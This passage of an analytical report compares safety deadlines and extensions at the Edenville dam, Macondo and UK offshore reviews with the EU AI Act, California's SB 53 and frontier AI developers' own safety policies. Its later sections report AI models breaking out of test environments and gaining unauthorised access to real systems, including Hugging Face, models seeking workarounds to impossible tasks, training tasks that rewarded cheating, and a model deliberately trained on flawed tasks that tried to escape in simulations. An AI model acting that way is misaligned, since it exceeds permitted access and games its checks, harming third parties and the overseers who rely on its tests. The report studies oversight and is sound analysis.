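By 2014 FERC was also asking for less. Its regional engineer accepted the proposed spillways as an interim improvement, knowing that they could not pass the full flood.

Boyce Hydro, which took over the licence in 2004, missed intermediate deadlines too. In December 2004, two days before a flood study was due, it asked for another month to finish it, and then missed the new date. FERC warned it in February 2005 that continued violations could lead to fines or the loss of its licence. But FERC did not issue a formal compliance order until June 2017, after more than 12 years of further meetings, rejected designs and new schedules.

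Boyce Hydro said it could not afford the work. FERC had reason to doubt this, because the company admitted in 2018 that it had never asked a bank for a loan, and it refused to disclose its assets. FERC also argued that if unprofitable owners could ignore their licences, any owner could escape its duties by claiming to lose money.

But the company was probably right about its income. *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* (France, Alvi and colleagues, 2022), the report of an independent team that FERC hired after the disaster, puts the cost of the upgrade at $5 million to $10 million. Boyce Hydro's four dams together had an average net income of between $68,000 and $380,000 a year. Even at the lowest cost and the highest income, the company would have had to save everything it earned for 13 years. FERC was entitled to insist on the work, but the company could not have saved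 enough in another two or three years.

### The dam collapsed before water reached the top

In May 2020 the area had heavy rain of a kind expected about once in 25 to 50 years. Because the ground was already saturated and partly frozen, the rain caused a flood expected only once in 100 to 200 years. On 19 May the lake rose about 5.5 feet above its normal level, three feet higher than its previous record. It was still at least a foot below the top of the dam when part of the embankment collapsed in less than ten seconds. The water then overwhelmed Sanford Dam downstream. Nobody died, mainly because a county emergency manager had ordered an early evacuation.

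The investigators attributed the collapse to static liquefaction, in which loose, wet sand suddenly loses its strength and flows. The builders had dumped the sand with little or no compaction, contrary to the specification, and had made the slope too steep.

For two decades FERC and the owners had argued about water flowing over the top of the dam. As with the corrosion at Davis-Besse, the failure was not the one they were trying to prevent. A full spillway upgrade would still have kept the lake lower and "almost certainly" prevented the collapse in May 2020, according to France and colleagues. The embankment would have remained weak, and a larger flood might have broken it later.

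Smaller improvements might not have saved the dam. The spillway gates opened only about seven feet because staff could not safely lift them further. Opening them fully would have lowered the lake by about a foot, but the investigators could not say whether that would have been enough.

A cheaper evaluation might have prevented the failure. Engineers had analysed the embankment's stability at only two places, neither in the section that failed. France and colleagues found that an ordinary stability analysis of that section would have shown it to be below the required standard, even though it would not have considered liquefaction. The owner could have afforded to flatten or support the slope, as it had done elsewhere on the dam. In 1994 a consultant had recommended drilling into the embankment the following summer to test the soil's strength. Nobody did the drilling, and neither FERC nor later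 consultants followed it up. It lapsed without anyone having to request a postponement, although Boyce Hydro had to ask repeatedly for more time to build a spillway.

The engineers also misjudged how urgently the spillway needed more capacity. Nobody had worked out how dangerous it was to wait, even though everyone knew that the dam failed FERC's standard. A 2005 review found that the dam could pass roughly a 200-year flood and listed this as a reason that overtopping was "less likely". A flood of that size has a 1 in 200 chance of happening in any year, so the chance of at least one in the 21 years between FERC's first letter and the collapse was about 1 in 10. The true risk of overtopping was probably higher, because the engineers' calculations of spillway capacity assumed that the gates could open fully.

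### Revoking the licence did not remove the lake

Boyce Hydro failed to meet six requirements of the 2017 compliance order, and in November 2017 FERC ordered it to stop generating electricity. A federal court partly suspended the November order in February 2018. FERC revoked the licence in September 2018.

Responsibility for the dam's safety then passed to Michigan, which had a much weaker standard. The state required a dam of this height to survive the flood from half of the most extreme rainfall. At Edenville, that meant a peak flow about 40% as large as the one FERC used. The dam had not changed, but its shortfall was much smaller under the state's standard. By early 2020, Michigan officials had concluded that the dam failed that standard too.

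Boyce Hydro had argued that losing the licence would take away the money it needed for repairs. FERC replied that revocation could not harm public safety, because Michigan had the power to regulate the dam. The investigators largely agreed with the owner and concluded that revocation had a "net negative effect" on safety. Revocation ended about half of the income from the company's four dams. It also stopped flow through the powerhouse, and that flow could have lowered the lake by up to 0.8 feet during the flood. Revocation probably did not decide the outcome, since any new owner would have needed several years to build the spillways.

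When Boyce Hydro lost its licence, FERC did not require it to alter or remove the dam. FERC's general policy was not to impose further requirements on a company that had already ignored its orders. This policy is understandable, but it left the company in charge of the same lake with less money. FERC had no power to order a controlled breach of the dam except in an emergency. Michigan did have that power, but it had been responsible for Edenville for only 20 months when the dam collapsed, and was still studying it. FERC later described Edenville as a "non-jurisdictional" facility.

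When Japan's nuclear regulator refused to extend its deadline in 2019, it could threaten to shut down the reactors, and a shutdown removes much of the danger. Shutting down a dam's turbines doesn't, because the water stays behind the dam. Even keeping the spillway gates open beforehand would have reduced the peak in May 2020 by only about 0.2 feet, though it would have lowered the lake by six to eight feet in normal conditions. FERC's penalties could hurt the owner without making the people downstream any safer.

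In April 2018 local lake associations asked FERC to wait until November while they looked into public ownership of the dam. FERC refused because of the long history of delay. A public body later arranged to buy the dams and planned to charge lakefront property owners for the upgrades. With hindsight, the investigators thought FERC should have kept the licence in force and worked with both the company and the future buyer. That would have meant another extension, but for a buyer that could raise the money for the upgrades.

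### Macondo and the five-year review

In April 2010 oil and gas escaped from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 workers. BP's own inquiry, the *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010), found that the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to close the well in such an emergency, did not seal it.

The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling at the time, had excused BP from some tests. *APD Departures at the Macondo Well Granted by MMS*, a list from BSEE, one of the agency's successors, includes several approvals from 22 May 2009. BP did not have to pressure-test one section of the steel pipe that lined the well, or the diverter system, which steers escaping gas away from the rig. It could test the diverter by closing it partway and leave the full closure until it next tested the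 blowout preventer.

These approvals concern other equipment, so they are not evidence that inadequate testing of the blowout preventer caused the disaster. To show that, investigators would have to identify the fault that stopped the preventer from sealing the well and establish that a postponed or reduced test would have found it. The preventer was also only one of several defences, so a missed test of it could explain only part of what happened. BP's inquiry examined separately how oil and gas entered the well without anyone noticing. The *Chief Counsel's Report*, written for the presidential commission on the disaster, has chapters on the cement in the well and on a test that should have revealed a leak.

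Britain requires offshore operators to re-examine the whole safety case as well as test individual parts. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, an operator must carry out a thorough review within five years of the regulator accepting the case, and at least every five years after that. The regulator can order an extra review at any time, and the operator must send it a summary of each review, including the results. The Health and Safety Executive's *Thorough Reviews* explains that the safety case lasts for the life of the installation. The review is supposed to give the operator, the workers and the regulator confidence that the case is still sound.

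The five-year thorough review of an offshore installation, like the ten-year reviews of nuclear plants, can catch small changes that have become dangerous together. But a rig can drill a well and leave it long before the next review, so the review cannot replace a test that is due this week. The review's description of the installation can also be out of date. HSE (2025) lists failings on offshore installations, including operators not following their own safety cases, particularly late in an installation's life. It also found that independent checks often confirmed only that maintenance had taken place, not that the safety equipment was in good condition.

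### Do intermediate deadlines help?

Both the railroads and Edenville had intermediate steps. Congress made a railroad's extra two years depend on steps it had already taken, so a railroad that had done too little could not qualify by promising to do more. At Edenville, FERC set dates for studies, designs, monthly reports and the start of construction. When Boyce Hydro missed a date, FERC usually set a later one.

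Stricter conditions alone might not have saved the dam. Boyce Hydro was a small company whose dams barely made a profit, whereas many of the railroads at risk received public subsidies. If FERC had responded to the first missed deadline in 2005 by fining the company or revoking its licence, it would have faced the same problem then as it did in 2018.

The missed flood study was an early sign that the owner might never build the spillways, and FERC could have used those 13 years to look for public money or a new owner. An intermediate deadline is most useful when the regulator has decided beforehand what it will do if the operator misses it, and has checked that this would reduce the danger.

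### Why these cases give no failure rate

These cases have long public records largely because something went wrong or a whole industry was late. Suppose regulators grant 1,000 extensions and five end in disaster. Investigators write hundreds of pages about those five, while the other 995 leave little more than a letter in a file. Someone who reads only the investigations will find an extension before every disaster but won't see the 995 that ended safely.

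Even the full count would not show how much danger the extensions added. If 1,000 similar operators without extensions also had five disasters, the extra time may have made no difference. But operators that ask for more time may be short of money or badly run, and so more likely than others to have an accident whatever the regulator decides.

Edenville was unusual even among dams with a known fault. The investigators were told that only about 1% of the dams FERC regulates have too little spillway capacity, and that FERC had never before revoked a licence mainly for that reason. It is unclear from the 1% figure how many of those dams' owners had extensions, or how many of the dams later failed. To estimate the risk of granting more time, regulators would need to record every extension, including the uneventful ones, and compare the results with those of similar operators that met their deadlines.

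## Which AI safety evaluations have legal deadlines, and who can move them?

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have also begun to face deadlines for safety work. The main deadlines cover general-purpose models, which can write, program and do many other tasks. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable ones, test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks.

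In the European Union, a law requires developers to manage these risks, but a voluntary code sets most of the dates. California sets its dates in law and lets developers change one of them.

### A binding duty with a voluntary timetable

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, according to the lawyers Massa, Grech and Scicluna. Every developer must keep certain documents and publish a summary of its training material. Under Article 55, developers whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, must also assess and reduce such risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers they must address, including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

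Most of the deadlines are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU AI Act. Developers can sign it or comply with the Act in another way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A signatory that misses one of the Code's dates breaks a voluntary commitment, but the Commission would have to establish a breach of the Act itself before it could fine the company.

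### The report due at launch

A signatory first writes a framework explaining how it will assess risks and how much risk it will accept. The signatory must approve the framework at least two weeks before launching a model in the EU, and give a copy to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within five business days of approval. The AI Office should therefore have the framework at least a week before launch.

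While developing the model, the company runs lighter tests at "trigger points", such as after a certain amount of training. It chooses these points itself but must justify them in the framework. Before launch, it must complete a full risk assessment and conclude, with a safety margin, that the risks are acceptable. It may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies.

The company presents the result to the AI Office in a Model Report, which explains why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. The company may deliver it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay.

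The extra time is only for delivering the report. The company must still finish the evaluation before launch, but the AI Office may be unable to check that it did. The interim report has to contain:

- the company's detailed reasons for considering the risks acceptable,
- the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold,
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, and
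- anything about the model that changes the wider risk, such as a much more efficient training method.

The full test results, samples of the model's output, the description of its safeguards and any reports from outside evaluators can be submitted later. For up to three weeks, the AI Office may therefore have the argument that the model is safe but not most of the evidence for it, while people are already using the model.

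A short delay for paperwork is reasonable, and the Code doesn't provide for a second one. But the condition concerns only the company's honesty, whereas a nuclear regulator would also ask how much risk the delay adds and what protects people in the meantime. The Code also doesn't make clear whether the AI Office must accept the company's good faith before the delay begins.

### When the report needs an update

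The Code sets different deadlines for updating a Model Report, depending on how it became outdated. It also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| What has happened | What the company owes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The company deliberately changes the model enough to undermine the safety argument | Updated Model Report | Complete before the company releases the change |
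| Other evidence undermines the safety argument | Updated Model Report | "A reasonable amount of time" |
| Six months have passed, for one of the company's most capable models | Updated Model Report | At least every six months |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Incident report | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Incident report | 5 days |
| A death | Incident report | 10 days |
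| Other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | Incident report | 15 days |

The Code gives examples of evidence that can undermine the safety argument. One of the conditions listed in the Model Report may be met, or people may start using the model in new ways. The model may become more capable with access to more tools or computing power. Researchers may find a better test, or a reason to think the old one was badly wrong. A serious incident or near miss also counts, even if it involved only a similar model. The NRC's concern about Davis-Besse likewise began with cracks at a different plant.

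"A reasonable amount of time" is the weakest of these deadlines because the Code gives no number of days for working out whether a model is still safe enough to sell. The company has five business days to send an update to the AI Office, or longer if it uses the 15-day delay, but the five days start only once it has approved the update internally. By contrast, a developer must report a serious cyberattack by its model within five days.

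The six-monthly update is stricter, because it is due even if nobody has noticed a problem. It has to rest on a full risk assessment, although the company can again reuse the parts that still apply. There are three exceptions. A company can skip the update if:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources have not changed since the last report,
- the company will launch a more capable model in less than a month, or
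- the model counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, a reference model for every risk the company has identified.

The first exception makes some sense, because software does not wear out like the jackscrew on an Alaska Airlines jet. But people can find new uses for an unchanged model, or discover abilities that earlier tests missed. The Code still requires an update if a company learns that either discovery seriously undermines the safety argument, but the exception removes the scheduled search for problems that nobody has noticed. That search is much of the value of a nuclear plant's ten-year review.

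The second exception spares a company from reporting on a model that will soon no longer be its best. It can also leave a model without any scheduled report updates. Suppose a company launches a model in January and a more capable one in late July. It can skip the July update to the first model's report because the new launch is less than a month away. After the launch, the first model may no longer be among the company's most capable, so the six-monthly duty may no longer apply, even if millions of people still use the model.

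This exception also relies on the company's forecast of its launch date. If the launch slips to October, the skipped update presumably becomes due, but the Code sets no new deadline for it. Boeing's forecasts for its anti-ice system show how unreliable such dates can be.

### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The AI Office's main powers are to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

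The AI Office can use these powers to set its own binding dates. Under the Act, a request for information must include a deadline for the reply, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer. The AI Office could therefore ask for the evidence behind an interim report before the 15 days are up, or demand a risk assessment from a developer that never signed the Code.

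The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq. Some covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring models after launch. According to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests.

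Over the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies within weeks. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

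These incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers a model before launch. Some legal experts think it applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The article suggests this broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

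If the official's reading is right, a model can be dangerous for months before any report on it is due in Europe. The Code commits signatories to assess risks throughout development and to continue only if they find the risks acceptable. But a company that uses a powerful model only on its own computers does not have to send the AI Office a Model Report until it decides to sell the model.

### Would anyone know if a report was late?

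It is unclear whether any developer has used the 15-day delay or missed a six-monthly update. Mondaq's list of subjects for the first requests does not include late reports, but this is weak evidence that every report arrived on time. Signatories send Model Reports to the AI Office and publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Code's provisions on delays and publication do not require anyone to announce that a company received extra time. By contrast, the NRC posted its decisions on Diablo Canyon's steel capsule in a public database.

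Outsiders therefore can't easily object. The Commission has set up a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, and another for businesses that build products on a developer's model. Both groups might learn that a report was late. Anyone can use a separate complaint tool, but the Commission describes it as a way to report providers of AI systems, meaning products built on models, rather than the models' developers.

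Developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena argues that nobody makes them disclose these choices as decisions. This is too strong for companies that have signed the Code, because they must explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed, and keep track of their key decisions in case the AI Office asks. But her criticism applies to any evaluation deadline, because a company that is running late can meet the deadline by testing less. The AI Office could detect this only by examining what the company tested as well as when it finished.

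### California lets the developer choose a schedule

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is binding and directly covers the internal use of models. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large frontier developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The section gives no grace period, so a developer that has not finished its report must delay the release.

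The developer still has some control over when it owes a new report, because it decides whether a change to a model is large enough to need one. Its published safety framework must describe how it makes that decision. A large developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. But the annual review covers the company's methods, and the section has no equivalent of the EU Code's six-monthly update for a model already in use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its Californian framework and the public summary of its European one.

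A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summary is due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and reports to the office in writing.

The section does not require the office to approve the schedule, or assign anyone to decide whether it is reasonable. It also does not define "reasonable" or set a maximum interval. A developer could choose to report every six months or once a year, and its schedule would stand unless somebody challenged it afterwards. An American airline has less freedom to postpone repairing a broken instrument, because it needs the FAA's approval for any extension after the first.

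Some flexibility may be justified. If a company assesses its models at each new stage of training, summaries tied to those stages may be more useful than four a year that repeat each other. But the law does not require a developer to give a reason for departing from the three-month schedule. This omission is odd, because a good reason would be easy to write down and the law does require a justification when a developer changes its framework.

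A second weakness in the wording is that it sets a schedule for sending summaries of assessments but not for carrying out the assessments. A company that assessed nothing during a quarter might have nothing to send. It would still have to follow its own framework, which must describe how it assesses risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. How often the company assesses these risks therefore depends largely on what it wrote in that framework.

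The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This should discourage a company from claiming to have done an assessment that it has not done, but it does not prevent the company from openly choosing a long interval between assessments. The section also does not require anyone to publish the internal-use summaries or the chosen schedule, so outsiders may not know what to challenge.

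### Europe postpones its rules for high-risk systems

In 2026 the EU also delayed part of the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The delay covers "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used where mistakes could seriously harm people. Massa and colleagues write that various key requirements now apply from December 2027. Makers of products such as medical devices, machinery and vehicles have until 2 August 2028, according to the accounting firm EY.

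This EU decision differs from the 15-day delay for a Model Report because legislators moved the starting date for a whole set of rules. No company had to show that its own system would be safe in the meantime, and no regulator examined the evidence for any particular system, so a company with a careless design gets the same extra time as one with a careful design.

The EU's new dates depend on the type of AI system, not on how much work a company has done. Congress demanded more when it postponed the deadline for automatic train control, because railroads had to show some progress to get the last two years of the extension.

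The postponement does not change the duties of general-purpose model developers. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over them on 2 August 2026, as planned. A developer therefore cannot use the Omnibus to excuse a late Model Report, even if its customers have until 2027 or 2028 to meet the high-risk rules for products that use the same model.

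## What have AI developers done when evaluations were late or inadequate?

Few AI evaluations have a firm legal deadline, so developers mostly follow timetables in safety policies they wrote themselves. When an evaluation has been late or inconclusive, they have changed the timetable, used a model before publishing the evidence, treated a model as dangerous until they knew more, or stopped work. Anthropic and OpenAI have described such decisions in some detail, though most of what is known comes from their own accounts.

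### Three days late

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, and required stronger safeguards for any model that reached one. Anthropic had to evaluate its models every three months to see how close they were to a threshold.

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. Anthropic (2026) explains in a log of changes to the policy that staff had used the time to improve "elicitation", which means getting a model to show everything it can do. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic then extended the interval between evaluations to six months, because the shorter schedule had pushed teams towards frequent tests instead of thorough ones.

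Anthropic responded to a three-day delay by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. The delay itself made little difference, and a rushed test can be worse than a late one, but the longer interval means the latest results are on average three months old instead of six weeks. Anthropic did not estimate how much a model might improve in the added time. A fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as computing power, would also trigger a full assessment, so the longer interval mattered less for a much larger training run.

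The same review found a more serious weakness. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts, so they could have underestimated the model even if they were done on time. Anthropic thought these omissions were unlikely to have hidden much ability, and began to track such gaps.

| Policy version | What Anthropic owes | When |
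|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Evaluation | Every 3 months |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full assessment | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or 6 months of improvements to a trained model |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Published Risk Report | Every 3 to 6 months |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Published Risk Report, complete up to a date at most 30 days earlier | Every 3 to 6 months |

Since version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has applied the interval to reports rather than tests. A Risk Report describes what the company's models can do, how it protects against misuse and sabotage, and why it considers the remaining risk justified. In July Anthropic allowed each report to cover events only up to a date as much as 30 days before publication, so that staff would not have to add last-minute changes. If the next report comes six months later, the public's latest full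 account will by then be up to seven months old. The policy fills the most important gap by requiring Anthropic to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

### Using a model before publishing the evidence

The policy also covers some models that Anthropic uses only internally. If Anthropic determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination, regardless of when staff began using the model. A company that takes longer to make the determination therefore has more time to report. Similarly, the EU Code's five days for sending an update start only when the company gives its approval.

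The next Risk Report must explain how Anthropic decided to use the model and whether the decision still looks reasonable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version.

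Internal use can also reveal problems that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work on long tasks. During limited use by OpenAI staff, the model failed in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before it restored limited access.

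OpenAI takes this as support for releasing models in stages and learning from each stage. The limited trial revealed the problem before many people had the model. But the model's failures also show that a developer can complete every planned evaluation and still not know whether a model is ready.

### From a promise to pause to a promise to explain

Until 2026, Anthropic presented its policy as a promise to stop if it could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Such promises were common. In an early comparison of three developers' policies, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development and deployment in all of them. (METR is a research organisation that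 tests AI models.)

Version 3.0 dropped the general promise. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

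Neither commitment applies if Anthropic is level with a careless rival, even though a close race like this is when a developer is under the most pressure to cut corners.

Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change. If it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and it would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Some of the safeguards it expected to need might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". The thresholds had also proved ambiguous, because a model could clearly approach one without anyone being able to show that it had crossed it.

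The critics mostly accept that these problems are real. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they note that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes more harshly that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he too would rather it said so openly than broke them silently.

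The timing of version 3.0 deserves more attention than critics give it in their main arguments. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned doing the work of a junior AI researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped that obligation. EDF similarly abandoned its limit of 700 cracked bricks at Hunterston B in the same safety case in which it predicted 781.

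Anthropic did examine the question in a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its Risk Reports partly address it too. As at Hunterston, the old limit may have been poor. But a company is not really bound by a threshold it can replace just when it becomes hard to tell whether its models have reached that threshold.

The argument about competitors describes the industry well, but it could justify almost any relaxation, because there will usually be a less careful rival. Nuclear operators face this problem less, since one regulator holds all the plants in a country to the same rules. Anthropic writes that outside bodies should decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund reply that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

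In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and the July version adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, was firmer about pausing. According to Fortune (2026), it committed OpenAI to pause development of any model that reached the "Critical" level of risk, so that the company could work out further safeguards.

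### Treating an uncertain model as dangerous

When a developer cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it can apply the stricter safeguards anyway. Anthropic did this for biological weapons risk in May 2025, when it introduced stronger protections for the relevant models, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Its models had passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high.

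OpenAI took the same approach to Astra, a model it was still developing. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical ability to carry out cyberattacks. It applied its strictest security to work with Astra and extended its monitoring to all use of the model with software tools. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. If it had waited for that conclusion before acting, it would have worked on the model under weaker security and monitoring for another 25 days.

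According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when the company's monitors report that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The operator of Davis-Besse got seven extra weeks partly because nobody could prove that its nozzles were leaking. Under a rule like OpenAI's, that uncertainty would have counted in favour of stopping.

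This approach takes extra resources, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power of the work it covers. It also works only if the stricter safeguards exist. Anthropic could put its biological protections in place at a reasonable cost, but it doubts that it could build the defences it had once envisaged for later models. Without such safeguards, a developer that assumes the worst has to stop, and Anthropic has withdrawn its commitment to do so.

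### When the tests stop giving answers

An evaluation can also be on time but fail to measure what the model can do. Anthropic's biology tests became too easy, so it supported a long laboratory trial to test whether AI helps people with the practical work. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. A trial therefore shows how dangerous an earlier model was, unlike the steel capsules at Diablo Canyon, which show the future condition of the reactor vessel.

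OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of hacking ability. A perfect score doesn't show how much more a model can do. OpenAI also worried about contamination, the possibility that the model had seen the test material during training. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed software flaws and asked experts to assess the model. The result was alarming enough to settle how OpenAI classified the model. A test that is too easy is a bigger problem when a developer uses it to show that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one.

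OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems outside its assigned task. In July, some of the company's other models had done this during a cybersecurity test, breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI recreated the situation with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests when its normal safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

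That is a large improvement, but its value depends on how many tests OpenAI ran. If a model makes no attempts in 100 tests, its true rate could still be about 3%, which matters for a model that carries out millions of tasks. The test also looks for a failure OpenAI already knew about, but the long-task model had shown a few weeks earlier that new failures can appear in ordinary use.

### Anthropic suspends its cyber evaluations

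OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to examine records of its own tests. Anthropic reports that it began this review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, after finding signs that its models had reached the internet. It then identified three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The earliest dated from April, so the problem had gone unnoticed for about three months.

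An outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake during testing. Anthropic accepts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence and had generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. It also blames the models for being willing to cause harm in order to finish a narrow task. But staff had told the models they had no internet access, which may have led them to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

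Anthropic's decision to pause the evaluations was reasonable, because running them had become dangerous. But a reactor operator who postpones an inspection because the shutdown is risky still has to show that the plant is safe without the inspection. Anthropic did not explain in its account of the pause what it would rely on instead if a model was due for release before the evaluations resumed.

Reuters reported that internal evaluations stopped only briefly and that external ones had resumed by 31 August after a pause of "several weeks". For the restart, Anthropic required outside evaluators to check before each evaluation that the test environment is sealed, to tell the model exactly what it may and may not do, and to monitor it as it works so that they can end the evaluation. They should also confirm that the task is possible, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for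 ways around it.

Anthropic also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on the riskier sets of tasks. The pause lasted several weeks, and some of these sets were still on hold at the end of August.

Anthropic had tried a more preventive pause in the spring, when it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them and some rewarded cheating. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month, had every repaired task re-certified, and found problems in more than 10%. To learn how such tasks affect a model, it later deliberately trained one on 80 flawed sets of tasks. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that the freeze was worth the lost time, although Anthropic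 concedes that flawed tasks still got through, sometimes because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings.

### OpenAI pauses training

OpenAI's pause went further. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then cleared the runs one at a time. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. Fortune described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development for safety reasons.

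OpenAI gave both the written threshold and the break-in as reasons for slowing down, but it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", so it is hard to tell which of the two stopped the training. If it was the break-in, the episode is weaker evidence of whether a developer will keep a promise to pause when nothing has yet gone wrong.

In August OpenAI said it would use smaller training runs to gather more evidence about the models' behaviour before going ahead with the largest one. This resembles a safety case applied to training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case for AI as an argument about deployment. The incidents of that summer happened during tests, before deployment, so a safety case prepared only for release would have come too late to prevent them.

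OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. It wrote that new safety and security requirements were in place, but it did not report what the smaller runs had shown. The restart may have been justified, but outsiders could not tell from that announcement.

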